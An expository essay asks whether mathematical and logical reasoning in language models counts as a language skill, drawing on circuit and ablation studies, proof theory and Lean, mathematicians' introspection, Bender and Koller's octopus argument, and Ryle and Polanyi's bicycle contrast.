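# Is mathematical and logical reasoning in language models a language skill?

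## What does it mean to call reasoning a language task?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Language models can translate, summarise, write computer code, do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and help mathematicians prove new theorems. Because the models learn largely from text and reply in text, some researchers regard their mathematical and logical reasoning as an outgrowth of language. Others think it is a separate ability that the models express through language, and a third group doubts that it is reasoning at all. The researchers disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "language" in different senses.

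### How a language model works

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol, and Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, puts the usual rate at one to three tokens per word. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes the two parts of a layer: an attention mechanism, which brings information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward block, which processes each vector by itself. The units of the feed-forward blocks are the model's neurons, and each of them combines its inputs into a single number. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

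$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{t-L}, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $L$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account, and $\theta$ is the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast store of text. After "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy" (Rothschild's example), the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word, "dog", and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that word-to-word frequencies are enough to predict "morning" after "Good". But word frequencies can't reliably supply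 the token after "equals" in a sum, and a model that can calculate will make smaller errors there than one that cannot. Learning to predict text can therefore give a model abilities that nobody set out to train.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. They also train "reasoning models", which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, by reward. The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as calculations or code, and this training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how these models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

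### What counts as reasoning

Researchers define reasoning loosely. Højer collected definitions such as "thinking about something in a logical manner", and a survey he cites also includes informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. The debate about mathematics and logic concerns narrower activities. Calculation applies a fixed procedure to numbers or symbols. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. For example, if all squares are rectangles and this figure is a square, then it is a rectangle. Induction goes from cases to a general rule, which may turn out to be wrong, as when someone sees 2, 4, 8, 16 and expects 32.

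Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ in which every $A_i$ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier lines, some $A_j$ and the statement $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$. If the earlier lines contain "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the next line may be "n is even". A program can check such a sequence line by line without understanding what a number is. Hilbert's definition specifies which outputs count as proofs, but not how a person or a machine finds one, and the dispute about language is mostly about how proofs are found.

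### Four senses of "language task"

| Sense | What the claim then amounts to | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | People can write down the problem and the answer. | Inspection of the task |
| Source | The system acquired the ability from text. | Comparison of models with different training data |
| Medium | The system carries out the steps in words. | Tests that remove or alter the written steps |
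| Mechanism | The machinery that handles grammar also does the reasoning. | Brain scans, brain damage, interference with parts of a model |

A simple arithmetic problem is enough to distinguish these senses. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) gave five language models problems such as "2 * 1 + 3" and the same problems in words, such as "two times one plus three".

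Both versions are language tasks in the format sense, since anyone can type the question and the answer. Chess games and knitting patterns are too, so being a language task in this sense implies little. For a pocket calculator, "2 * 1 + 3" is a language task only in format. The calculator displays 5, although nobody trained it on text and nothing inside it handles grammar.

For a language model fresh from pretraining, the answer in the source sense is also yes, because it has learned only from text. But models don't learn the two versions equally well from text. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such models on addition and subtraction with two- and three-digit numbers. The median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. A plausible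 reason is that people write most arithmetic in digits. The result counts against the view that calculation is simply fluency in English, because the models should then have found the English version easy.

In the medium sense, the answer depends on how the model works through the problem. Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token each model produced, so the models couldn't write out steps such as "two times one is two" before answering. Llama-3.1-8B still got 96.0% of the sums right in digits and 85.2% in words, so it solved most of the sums posed in words without writing any steps. A reasoning model that writes a chain of thought for the same sum does put its steps into words, at least in its output.

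Kisako and colleagues studied the mechanism sense by looking for circuits, small parts of a model that are each enough to reproduce its behaviour on one task. The circuits for the sum in digits and the sum in words were relatively alike. The models used a different circuit when told to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in English without working it out, even though the expression was the same. Circuits for grammar did poorly at sums. If that finding holds, the sum is a language task by source but not by mechanism. The opposite is also conceivable. If humans were born with machinery for grammar, and the same machinery did sums, then sums would be a language task by mechanism but not by source.

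### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence, and much of the research on mechanism starts from that distinction. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It covers word forms (an English speaker can tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not), word meanings and grammar. In "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", for example, the verb agrees with "dogs" rather than the nearer "bedroom". Functional linguistic competence is the use of language to get things done. It draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, the ability to keep track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social understanding.

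The term "functional linguistic competence" can mislead, because Mahowald and colleagues define it by capacities that are not specific to language. In their scheme, a person who solves a written maths problem shows functional linguistic competence, even though they do the mathematics outside the brain's language network. This network consists of the areas that respond to words and sentences but respond little to other demanding tasks.

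Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal from functional competence to block two inferences: that a system that writes fluently must reason well, and that a system that fails at logic must be a poor model of language. They judged that the models of the time were close to human level in formal competence in English. Even a model trained on roughly as much text as a child hears scored 86% on a test of grammatical judgement, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence was patchy. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add two-digit numbers but did badly with three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still failed with large numbers. Mahowald and colleagues suspected that next-word prediction alone would not close the gap between the two kinds of competence, and that models would need or benefit from separate machinery for reasoning, either built in or formed during training.

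That verdict no longer describes what models can do. According to Quanta Magazine's essay, reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry. The distinction between the two competences still holds, because a system could excel at both and use different parts for each. Mahowald and colleagues had also allowed for such progress, arguing that a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from text alone.

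Critics have objected that the line between formal and functional skills is hard to draw, and Mahowald and colleagues concede some of this. They count the meanings of words and sentences as formal and general conceptual knowledge as functional, so "semantics" includes both. So does pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. These border cases matter less for arithmetic, which is easy to distinguish from grammar.

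Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, raise a difficulty that does apply to arithmetic. An experimenter can ask a person who has lost language to compose music or solve a puzzle without words, but a text-only model can be tested only through text, so every test of its thinking also tests its reading. A model that fails at "two times one plus three" may be unable to calculate, or it may have failed to connect the words with a calculation it can do. Varying the notation and examining the model's internals both help distinguish these explanations.

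Lupyan and colleagues go further and deny that the line separates language from thought. They accept that a model probably uses different mechanisms for noun-verb agreement and medical diagnosis. But they think it would be a mistake to infer that the ability to diagnose is independent of language, since training on language produced it.

### Dissociations and ablation

A dissociation is evidence that one ability can be lost or left idle while another works. Neuropsychologists find dissociations in people with brain damage. For example, a stroke might leave someone able to chat but unable to do long division. The two abilities may use different parts of the brain, or they may share one part and long division may need more of it. A single dissociation cannot rule out the second explanation.

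A double dissociation, in which some people have one ability impaired and another spared while others show the reverse, can rule out, or nearly rule out, that one ability is merely harder than the other. If it were, damage should always impair the harder one first. Mahowald and colleagues describe a double dissociation between language and knowledge of the world. Some people with language disorders struggle to form sentences but still reason normally about objects and events. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, keep the ability to speak but lose facts such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

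Even a double dissociation between language and reasoning does not settle whether reasoning develops through language. Lupyan and colleagues argue that language processing may become specialised and separate as people gain expertise, after language has already shaped the rest of their thinking. An adult who can still do arithmetic after losing language may have needed language to learn arithmetic.

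Researchers can deliberately produce dissociations in a language model through ablation, which means switching off or overwriting part of the model to see which abilities suffer. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most for language in general. The model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by several orders of magnitude. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) overwrote neurons with the values those neurons have when the model processes a slightly different problem. They found a double dissociation, in which overwriting language neurons mostly spared reasoning and overwriting neurons for formal reasoning mostly spared language.

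Ablation can mislead because a model may have spare capacity, so removing a part it normally uses may change nothing. Functions may also overlap. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the categories of aphasia (language loss after brain injury or disease) to models, reports both distinct circuits for particular language functions and dense entanglement among them. Ablation also tests whether a part is necessary, while a circuit study tests whether it is sufficient, and the two can give different results.

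### The main camps

Lupyan and colleagues and Rothschild hold that reasoning grows out of language. Very few people could invent number words, but anyone who learns a language that has them can think about exact quantities more easily. Language also compresses information. Rothschild points out that a poor-quality 30-second video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A system that draws conclusions from descriptions therefore has far less to process than one that works from images. His main evidence is that only AI systems with extensive training in natural language reason well across many subjects. He was writing about general inference, however, and in 2024 he still listed logic and mathematics among the models' weak points. A direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Lupyan and colleagues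 predict that those trained without language would struggle with analogies and abstract relations.

Mahowald and colleagues and Han and colleagues take the view that reasoning is a separate ability reached through language, relying on dissociations between the two in brains and in models. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko is an author of both papers and of de Varda and colleagues' study of sums, so a good part of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, though Kisako and colleagues reached a similar result elsewhere. This view and the outgrowth view could both be true, since this one is about how reasoning works and the outgrowth view is chiefly about where it comes from.

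The third camp holds that models only imitate reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of a model that continues "smoke" with "fire" because the two words often occur together in its training data. Højer argues more formally that a reasoner should respond alike to logically equivalent problems, so if $x_i$ and $x_j$ have the same logical content, the probabilities of what follows should be nearly the same. Next-token training does not enforce this. The gap between sums in digits and sums in words is the kind of failure he has in mind. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, suspects that even reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", a process closer to pattern matching than to reasoning.

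Defenders have two replies. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that people also make logical errors and get confused by phrasing, yet nobody concludes that people cannot think. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that some of the best-known failures came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. New results have not ended the argument. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but added that Alpöge had guided the work for months, with heavy use of the proof-checking program Lean. Those are good reasons for caution about how well the method will work in other fields, but they do not show that Claude's share of the work was imitation.

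Several authors take intermediate positions. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) grants that earlier models may have been "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine text by probability, but argues that a model that works through its own intermediate steps does part of what people do when they reason. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats AI as an "alien intelligence" with mechanisms unlike human ones in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) proposes that if language models think at all, they probably think purely by association. On that view, a model might write a valid proof without deducing anything.

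## Is mathematics itself a language?

Mathematical notation has a vocabulary and a grammar. "2 + 3 = 5" is a well-formed formula, for example, and "+ 2 = 3 5" is not. Logicians use the term "formal language" for any set of symbols with exact rules for combining them. If mathematics is a language in this sense, it may seem unsurprising that a language model can learn it. The argument goes as follows:

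1. A proof is a finite string of symbols.
2. Whether a proof is valid depends only on the form of the string.
3. A language model can master the form of strings.
4. Therefore, a language model can master proof.

### Checking a proof by its form

A proof in Hilbert's sense is a string, and its validity depends on its form. A short example uses modus tollens, the rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false (written ¬Q), then P is false (¬P). Let P be "n is divisible by 4" and Q be "n is even". If n is not even, it follows that n is not divisible by 4.

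| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P ⇒ Q | Premise |
| 2 | ¬Q | Premise |
| 3 | (P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (¬Q ⇒ ¬P) | Axiom |
| 4 | ¬Q ⇒ ¬P | From lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬P | From lines 2 and 4 |

A program can check line 4 just by comparing symbols. Line 3 must consist of line 1, an arrow and line 4, and it does. Line 5 passes in the same way, because line 4 consists of line 2, an arrow and line 5. The derivation would pass whatever P meant, even if P were false. If someone starts from P ⇒ Q and Q and tries to conclude P, the program rejects the step because no line has the form Q ⇒ P. The step is indeed invalid, since every number divisible by 4 is even, but 6 is even and not divisible by 4.

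Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and which then checks the proofs. In Lean, modus tollens takes one line:

```
theorem modus_tollens (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (nq : ¬Q) : ¬P := fun p => nq (h p)
```

Lean treats a proof of P → Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and a proof of ¬Q as a function that turns any proof of Q into a contradiction. The part after ":=" takes a supposed proof p of P, applies h to get a proof of Q, and applies nq to get a contradiction, so P must be false. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every function receives the kind of input it accepts. In longer proofs, users write commands called "tactics" that build pieces of the proof automatically, and the kernel checks the result.

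Because Lean's kernel checks the proof, a mathematician does not have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Most published proofs are written in prose and leave out steps that Lean requires but a trained reader can fill in. Still, a mathematician can in principle write out every step of a proof, which nobody can do for a skill like riding a bicycle.

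### Finding a proof

The weak point of the argument is the word "master", which could mean recognising a valid proof or producing one. These are very different abilities. In 1928 Hilbert and the logician Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide whether any statement of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some", and a statement is valid if it is true whatever its non-logical symbols stand for. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists.

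Kurt Gödel had already shown that every valid first-order statement has a proof. A program could therefore eventually find a proof of any valid statement by generating every possible string in order of length and checking each one. But if the statement is not valid, the search may never end, and no program can recognise all such cases and stop. Even when a proof exists, the method is impractical, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10³⁴ strings of just 20 symbols.

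Church and Turing's result shows that being able to check proofs does not provide a general method for finding them. This limit applies to people as much as to machines, so it does not show that language models can't find proofs, and models have found important new ones. At each point in a proof there are many legal steps, but few are useful, so the prover has to guess well. A model may learn to do this from the text of earlier proofs, but guessing well is a further ability that does not follow from the fact that proofs are strings.

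The argument also proves too much. Players record chess games as strings of moves, with exact rules for which strings are legal. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape, is a neural network of broadly the same type as a language model. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that AlphaFold often arranges parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never been given data on one. Few people would call this a linguistic achievement. The argument works only if "language" changes its meaning halfway through, from the logician's formal language to a natural language such as English. It establishes only that proof is a language task in the format sense.

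### Mathematicians who think without words

Mathematicians' own accounts of how they find proofs give little support to the idea that they do it in words. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard (1945), in *An Essay on the Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, reported that words were entirely absent from his mind when he was really thinking. So were algebraic signs, except in easy calculations. He gave the example of the classic proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, applied to finding a prime greater than 11, and set each step beside the picture in his mind:

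| Step in the proof | Hadamard's mental picture |
|---|---|
| Take all the primes up to 11: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11. | A confused mass |
| Multiply them to get N (2,310). | A point rather far from the mass |
| Add 1 to get N + 1 (2,311). | A second point just beyond the first |
| N + 1 is either prime or has a prime divisor, which must be greater than 11. | A place between the mass and the first point |

The picture contains nothing about divisibility. Hadamard thought this was an advantage, because a more detailed picture might have misled him. He used the picture to keep the whole argument in view and remember how the steps fitted together. He was only dimly aware of the steps themselves until he needed to make them precise.

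Hadamard then asked mathematicians who had been born in America or lived there how they thought. Nearly all of them said they used vague images and avoided both words and exact signs. Among the exceptions, George Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them in his head, Norbert Wiener thought sometimes with words and sometimes without, and George Pólya found that a decisive idea often came with a well-chosen word. Albert Einstein wrote that the elements of his thought were visual and sometimes muscular, and that he had to search laboriously for words later.

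This evidence is limited because Hadamard gave no figures, his correspondents were few and eminent, and introspection reveals only conscious thought. He thought mathematical words were probably present at the fringe of his own consciousness. Still, the reports make it hard to maintain that mathematical discovery must take place in sentences. Hadamard made a related point about Hilbert's axioms for geometry, which begin with three systems of "things" called points, lines and planes, without specifying what they are. Although the proofs do not logically need pictures, Hilbert's book has diagrams on nearly every page, and Hadamard had no doubt that geometrical intuition had guided Hilbert throughout.

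### Thought as an inner language

Hadamard's reports concern the words of natural languages, but some philosophers and linguists believe that people think in a different kind of language. Jerry Fodor argued for this in *The Language of Thought* (1975). *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the hypothesis that much of thought takes place in word-like mental symbols, which have a language-like syntax and meanings that combine as the symbols do. On this view, people use English only to communicate thoughts they already have in these symbols. If Fodor is right, Hadamard could have been thinking in a language without using any words, and mathematics could be a language task that has nothing to do with English.

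Rothschild thinks there is little evidence for a single, general code of this kind, and notes that even recent defenders of the idea suggest several smaller ones. He also argues that language models show a system can learn to reason in a natural language without first having a language of thought, a possibility Fodor had dismissed. This is a good objection to Fodor's view of what learning requires, but it doesn't establish whether humans have an inner code or whether a model develops one during training.

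Noam Chomsky connects mathematics to language more directly, by deriving number from grammar. Mendívil-Giró (2025), in *The Number Sense and the Language Instinct*, sets out the idea. Chomsky holds that the syntax of human languages rests on one operation, Merge, which takes two items X and Y and forms the set {X, Y}. Merge can then apply to its own output. It can join "ate" and "carrots", then add "Mary", and then put "Mary ate carrots" inside "John said that Mary ate carrots", and so on without limit. Now imagine a language whose only word is "one". Merging that word with itself gives a structure that can stand for two, merging again gives three, and each further step gives the next number. This is the successor function, S(n) = n + 1, and addition follows from it:

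$$m + 0 = m, \qquad m + S(n) = S(m + n)$$

So 3 + 2 is S(S(3)), or 5. Mendívil-Giró combines this with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's theory that people and other animals share an innate sense of the numbers up to three or four. On the combined account, Merge gave people the idea that they could always add one more, and some cultures later invented numerals.

Mendívil-Giró's most specific evidence comes from children learning to count. The linguist Charles Yang devised an equation that uses the number of irregular verbs a child knows to calculate how many regular ones the child must know before treating the past tense as a rule. English has 17 irregular number words below one hundred, and Chinese has 12. Applied to counting, the equation predicts that English-speaking children will realize that counting can go on forever once they can count to 72, and Chinese-speaking children once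 they can count to 46. Earlier studies had found a sudden improvement in English-speaking children once they reached 72.

The fit is impressive, but it mainly concerns numerals, which are words. Children could learn them as they learn verb endings, even if they did sums using quite different mental processes. The derivation of the successor function from Merge is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many other operations that can apply to their own output could generate the numbers. Even if Chomsky is right about people, his view has no direct implications for language models. By "language" he means an innate system that evolved mainly for thought, and nobody builds that system into a network before training it on text.

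Peter Carruthers's *The Cognitive Functions of Language* (2002) argues, in Rothschild's summary, that natural language is what allows people to combine ideas from different domains, as "left of the blue wall" combines a direction with a colour. If so, someone might need language to turn a story about trains and timetables into an equation but not to solve the equation, which stays within the domain of number. Rothschild himself thinks language makes many such combinations easier but need not be the only way to achieve them.

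### Form and meaning

A system could be good at manipulating mathematical strings and still have no idea what they mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that this must be the case for any system that learns only from form. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

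$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The training data of a model that learns only by predicting strings contains many examples of e but no pairs, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn the relation M, however much text it is trained on.

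They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It does well at small talk. But when the other person describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can't give useful advice, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with an object. It also can't help when that person asks how to fight off a bear with sticks.

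Bender and Koller also argued, wrongly, that arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that had learned only to predict text. When they gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals", its continuations included seven, six, ten and five. But the models that de Varda and colleagues tested had only been pretrained, and they typically got most of the harder sums written in digits right.

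*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a set of teaching materials, asks students where the argument about arithmetic might have gone wrong. Bender and Koller's discussion of computer code suggests an answer. They imagined a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program, and they argued that the text of a program does not include information on how to execute it. But they conceded that public code contains unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. They wrote that a learner could get some of the meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. The string "3 + 5 = 8" is much like a unit test for addition, and the internet is full of such strings. Text can therefore contain actual examples of addition, though it can only describe physical objects such as coconuts.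 Pretrained models have evidently learned from these examples without anyone pointing them out.

The teaching materials also suggest that the octopus could start with constants such as π, since they are the same underwater as on land. It would need to prefer simple explanations, because any set of messages is compatible with endless theories of what they are about.

### Why mathematics is the hardest case for Bender and Koller

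Bender and Koller's argument fits mathematics poorly, because so much of mathematical meaning consists of relations among symbols and concepts. The argument is meant to cover mathematics, since they allow that people can talk about abstract worlds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists "prime number" among the concepts that people do not ground directly in perception. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that even for professional mathematicians, the meaning of an axiom lies in its role within a formal system.

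Piantadosi and Hill develop this into a general reply, which philosophers call conceptual role theory: a concept has its meaning largely through its relations to other concepts. A symbol such as AND means "and" only because of how it combines with TRUE and FALSE. Logicians can even construct all three from operations that have nothing to do with truth, a technique called Church encoding. Let TRUE be the operation that takes two items and returns the first, and let FALSE return the second. Then define

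$$\mathrm{AND}(p, q) = p(q, \mathrm{FALSE})$$

A symbol that gives q when p is TRUE, and FALSE when p is FALSE, behaves exactly like "and". On the conceptual role view, it therefore means "and", whatever it is made of. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a neural network could come to represent logic this way, by adjusting its weights until its internal states interact as the logical symbols do.

*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) defends a conclusion like Bender and Koller's, that a model's words remain detached from their meanings. It argues that a model learns which words follow which, but not the speakers' concepts or how those concepts map to words. Arithmetic partly supports this argument. Suppose that a system takes every numeral to stand for twice its usual value, so that "3" means six and "5" means ten. Every true addition remains true, and so does every true multiplication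 if the meaning of "times" is suitably adjusted. Nobody could discover the mistake from the system's proofs, and within pure mathematics it is hard to see what the mistake would be. It would show up when the system counted things, because it would report six sheep as "3". Relations among symbols may therefore be enough for proving theorems about numbers but not for applying them to things.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role theory traditionally requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, not just to which words are similar. By this standard, a model that associates "prime" with "odd" and "divisor" does not have the concept if it accepts 15 as a prime.

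Some evidence suggests that text prediction teaches models about inference. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used models' probabilities to judge whether one sentence entails another, and scored well above chance across many datasets. But the test that worked was the reverse of the one that theory had predicted. The theory assumed that writers avoid redundancy, and they often don't. Proofs are an extreme case, since each new line states something that already follows from the axioms and premises.

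A different reply is that speakers do not need their own contact with what they talk about. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that many philosophers think words refer through their history of use in a community. People can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, and perhaps a model that learns from a community's text inherits reference in the same way. This reply matters more for talk about Peano than for talk about numbers, because it is unclear that anyone has perceptual contact with numbers.

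### What natural language might add

Rothschild asks only whether models draw reasonable inferences, not whether they really understand. He also rejects the idea that a model's one real skill is language. A system could be fluent and still reason badly. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it might reply that birds build nests in many states. Language models do far better, so they must have learned more than how to write good sentences.

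Rothschild's explanation is that natural language is compact enough to make general inference computationally tractable. For example, there are far fewer possible next words than next frames of a video. He says he would be proved wrong if a video-prediction system with no language training reasoned well about causes, agents and numbers, or if a game-playing system picked up new games as fast as people do. In a May 2026 note, he added that reasoning models support his conclusions.

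Rothschild's argument is about English and other natural languages, and he explicitly excludes mathematical notation from it. He writes that number systems and chess notation are also compact and abstract, but are not versatile enough for general reasoning. Compactness still matters for mathematics, however. Rothschild attributes the success of neural networks at chess and Go partly to these games' discrete positions and clear signal of winning or losing. Formal proof has both features, since each line is a short string and a program such as Lean can check whether the proof is correct. By Rothschild's reasoning, a network might therefore learn to find formal proofs without knowing any English, though it could not understand a problem described in words.

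## Why is riding a bicycle held up as the contrast?

Cycling is the standard contrast for people who regard mathematics as a language task, because a book can contain a complete proof but people do not learn to ride a bicycle by reading. The contrast goes back to two mid-twentieth-century philosophers, Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi. Neither thought that people could do mathematics or logic without the kind of knowledge that cycling needs.

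### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. He was attacking the "intellectualist legend", the idea that acting intelligently means consulting the right facts and then acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* presents his main argument as a regress. Considering a fact is itself something a person can do well or badly. If every intelligent act required considering a fact first, that act of considering would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle added that no list of truths would make a stupid player of a game clever.

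Polanyi used the bicycle as an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and returned to it in later papers. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that a cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride well. He called this kind of knowledge tacit. Riders rely on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and he thought a rider who attended only to the movements would be unable to continue. Teaching helps, but the pupil still has to find the movement the teacher's words are meant to produce, and so discovers something the teacher could not say.

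Polanyi concluded that such an art can pass only from person to person. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* quotes him saying that an art unused for a generation is "altogether lost". Euclid's written proofs could survive a generation of neglect if someone could still read them.

### The rule for a steady turn

Polanyi also wrote that, to correct a lean, a cyclist must follow a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the angle of lean. The exact formula for a steady turn takes only a few lines to derive.

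Suppose that a bicycle and rider have mass $m$, travel at speed $v$ and lean at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, with their centre of mass at a distance $h$ from the line where the wheels touch the ground. Gravity tips them over with a torque (a turning effect) of $mgh\sin\theta$. In the rider's frame of reference, a turn of radius $r$ also produces a centrifugal force $mv^2/r$, which tips them back up with a torque of $(mv^2/r)h\cos\theta$. In a steady turn, as the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding* explains, the two torques balance:

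$$mgh\sin\theta = \frac{mv^2}{r}\,h\cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

The mass and the height cancel out. At a lean of 5 degrees, with $g$ = 9.81 m/s², the turning radius is about 19 metres at 4 m/s and about 75 metres at 8 m/s. For small angles, $\tan\theta$ is nearly proportional to $\theta$, which gives Polanyi's version.

A person could memorize this derivation and still fall off at once. The formula gives the radius at which a lean stays constant, but not how to get into or out of the lean. It is also least useful at the speeds where beginners wobble. At 1 m/s, a 5-degree lean requires a turn with a radius of 1.2 metres, not much more than the distance between the wheels. At very low speeds, the Swiss Physical Society notes, the centrifugal force of a steady turn is too weak, and riders depend on a brief sideways force from turning the handlebars quickly.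 Nobody can measure a lean, do the division and set the handlebars before the lean has changed.

Cyclists also don't follow the formula without knowing it, though Polanyi believed they did. Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, points to the tracks that wet tyres leave on dry ground, which show that a rider entering a turn quickly first steers briefly away from it. This makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most riders believe they just turn the handlebars the way they want to go. Gourlay calls Polanyi's account "completely wrong", which is fair criticism of the claim about what riders do but too harsh on the formula, because its physics is sound.

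Doyle, the psychologist whose work Gourlay relied on, fitted a bicycle with sensors for lean, direction and steering angle in *The Skill of Bicycle Riding* (1987). Ordinary bicycles partly steer themselves. Physics Today's *Bicycle stability in no hands riding* explains that the front wheel touches the ground about 5 centimetres behind the point where the steering axis would meet it, so leaning the bicycle turns the wheel towards the lean. Doyle built a bicycle without this self-steering, so that every correction had to come from the rider, and blindfolded his riders to limit the senses they could use. Their handlebar movements continuously copied the rate at which the bicycle was tipping, after a short delay. They also made occasional short pushes to control the angle of lean. A computer simulation that steered this way behaved almost exactly like the real riders.

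Doyle therefore put into words much of what Polanyi said cyclists could not tell. But describing a skill does not necessarily teach it. *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, published in ACM Ubiquity, describes an expert cyclist who tried a bicycle with reversed steering, on which turning the handlebars left turns the wheel right. Although he could learn that fact in seconds, he needed eight months to learn to ride the bicycle.

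### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that Ryle was wrong to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They started from the grammatical resemblance between "Marie knows how to play the piano" and "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper". Mary knows where to find one if she knows a fact that answers the question "where?". By analogy, Marie knows how to play if there is some way of playing that she knows is a way for her to play. Ryle's regress need not follow, because people can act on a fact without considering it first. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without first thinking that this will open the door.

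The obvious objection is that people can know such facts and still lack the skill. Suppose a learner watches a swimmer and an instructor truthfully says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows that this is a way to swim but still can't swim. Defenders reply that the learner must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a form that can guide action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find this notion obscure, and that some suspect it is Ryle's know-how under another name. Other critics point out that Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, which never takes a "that" clause, so English grammar may be a poor guide.

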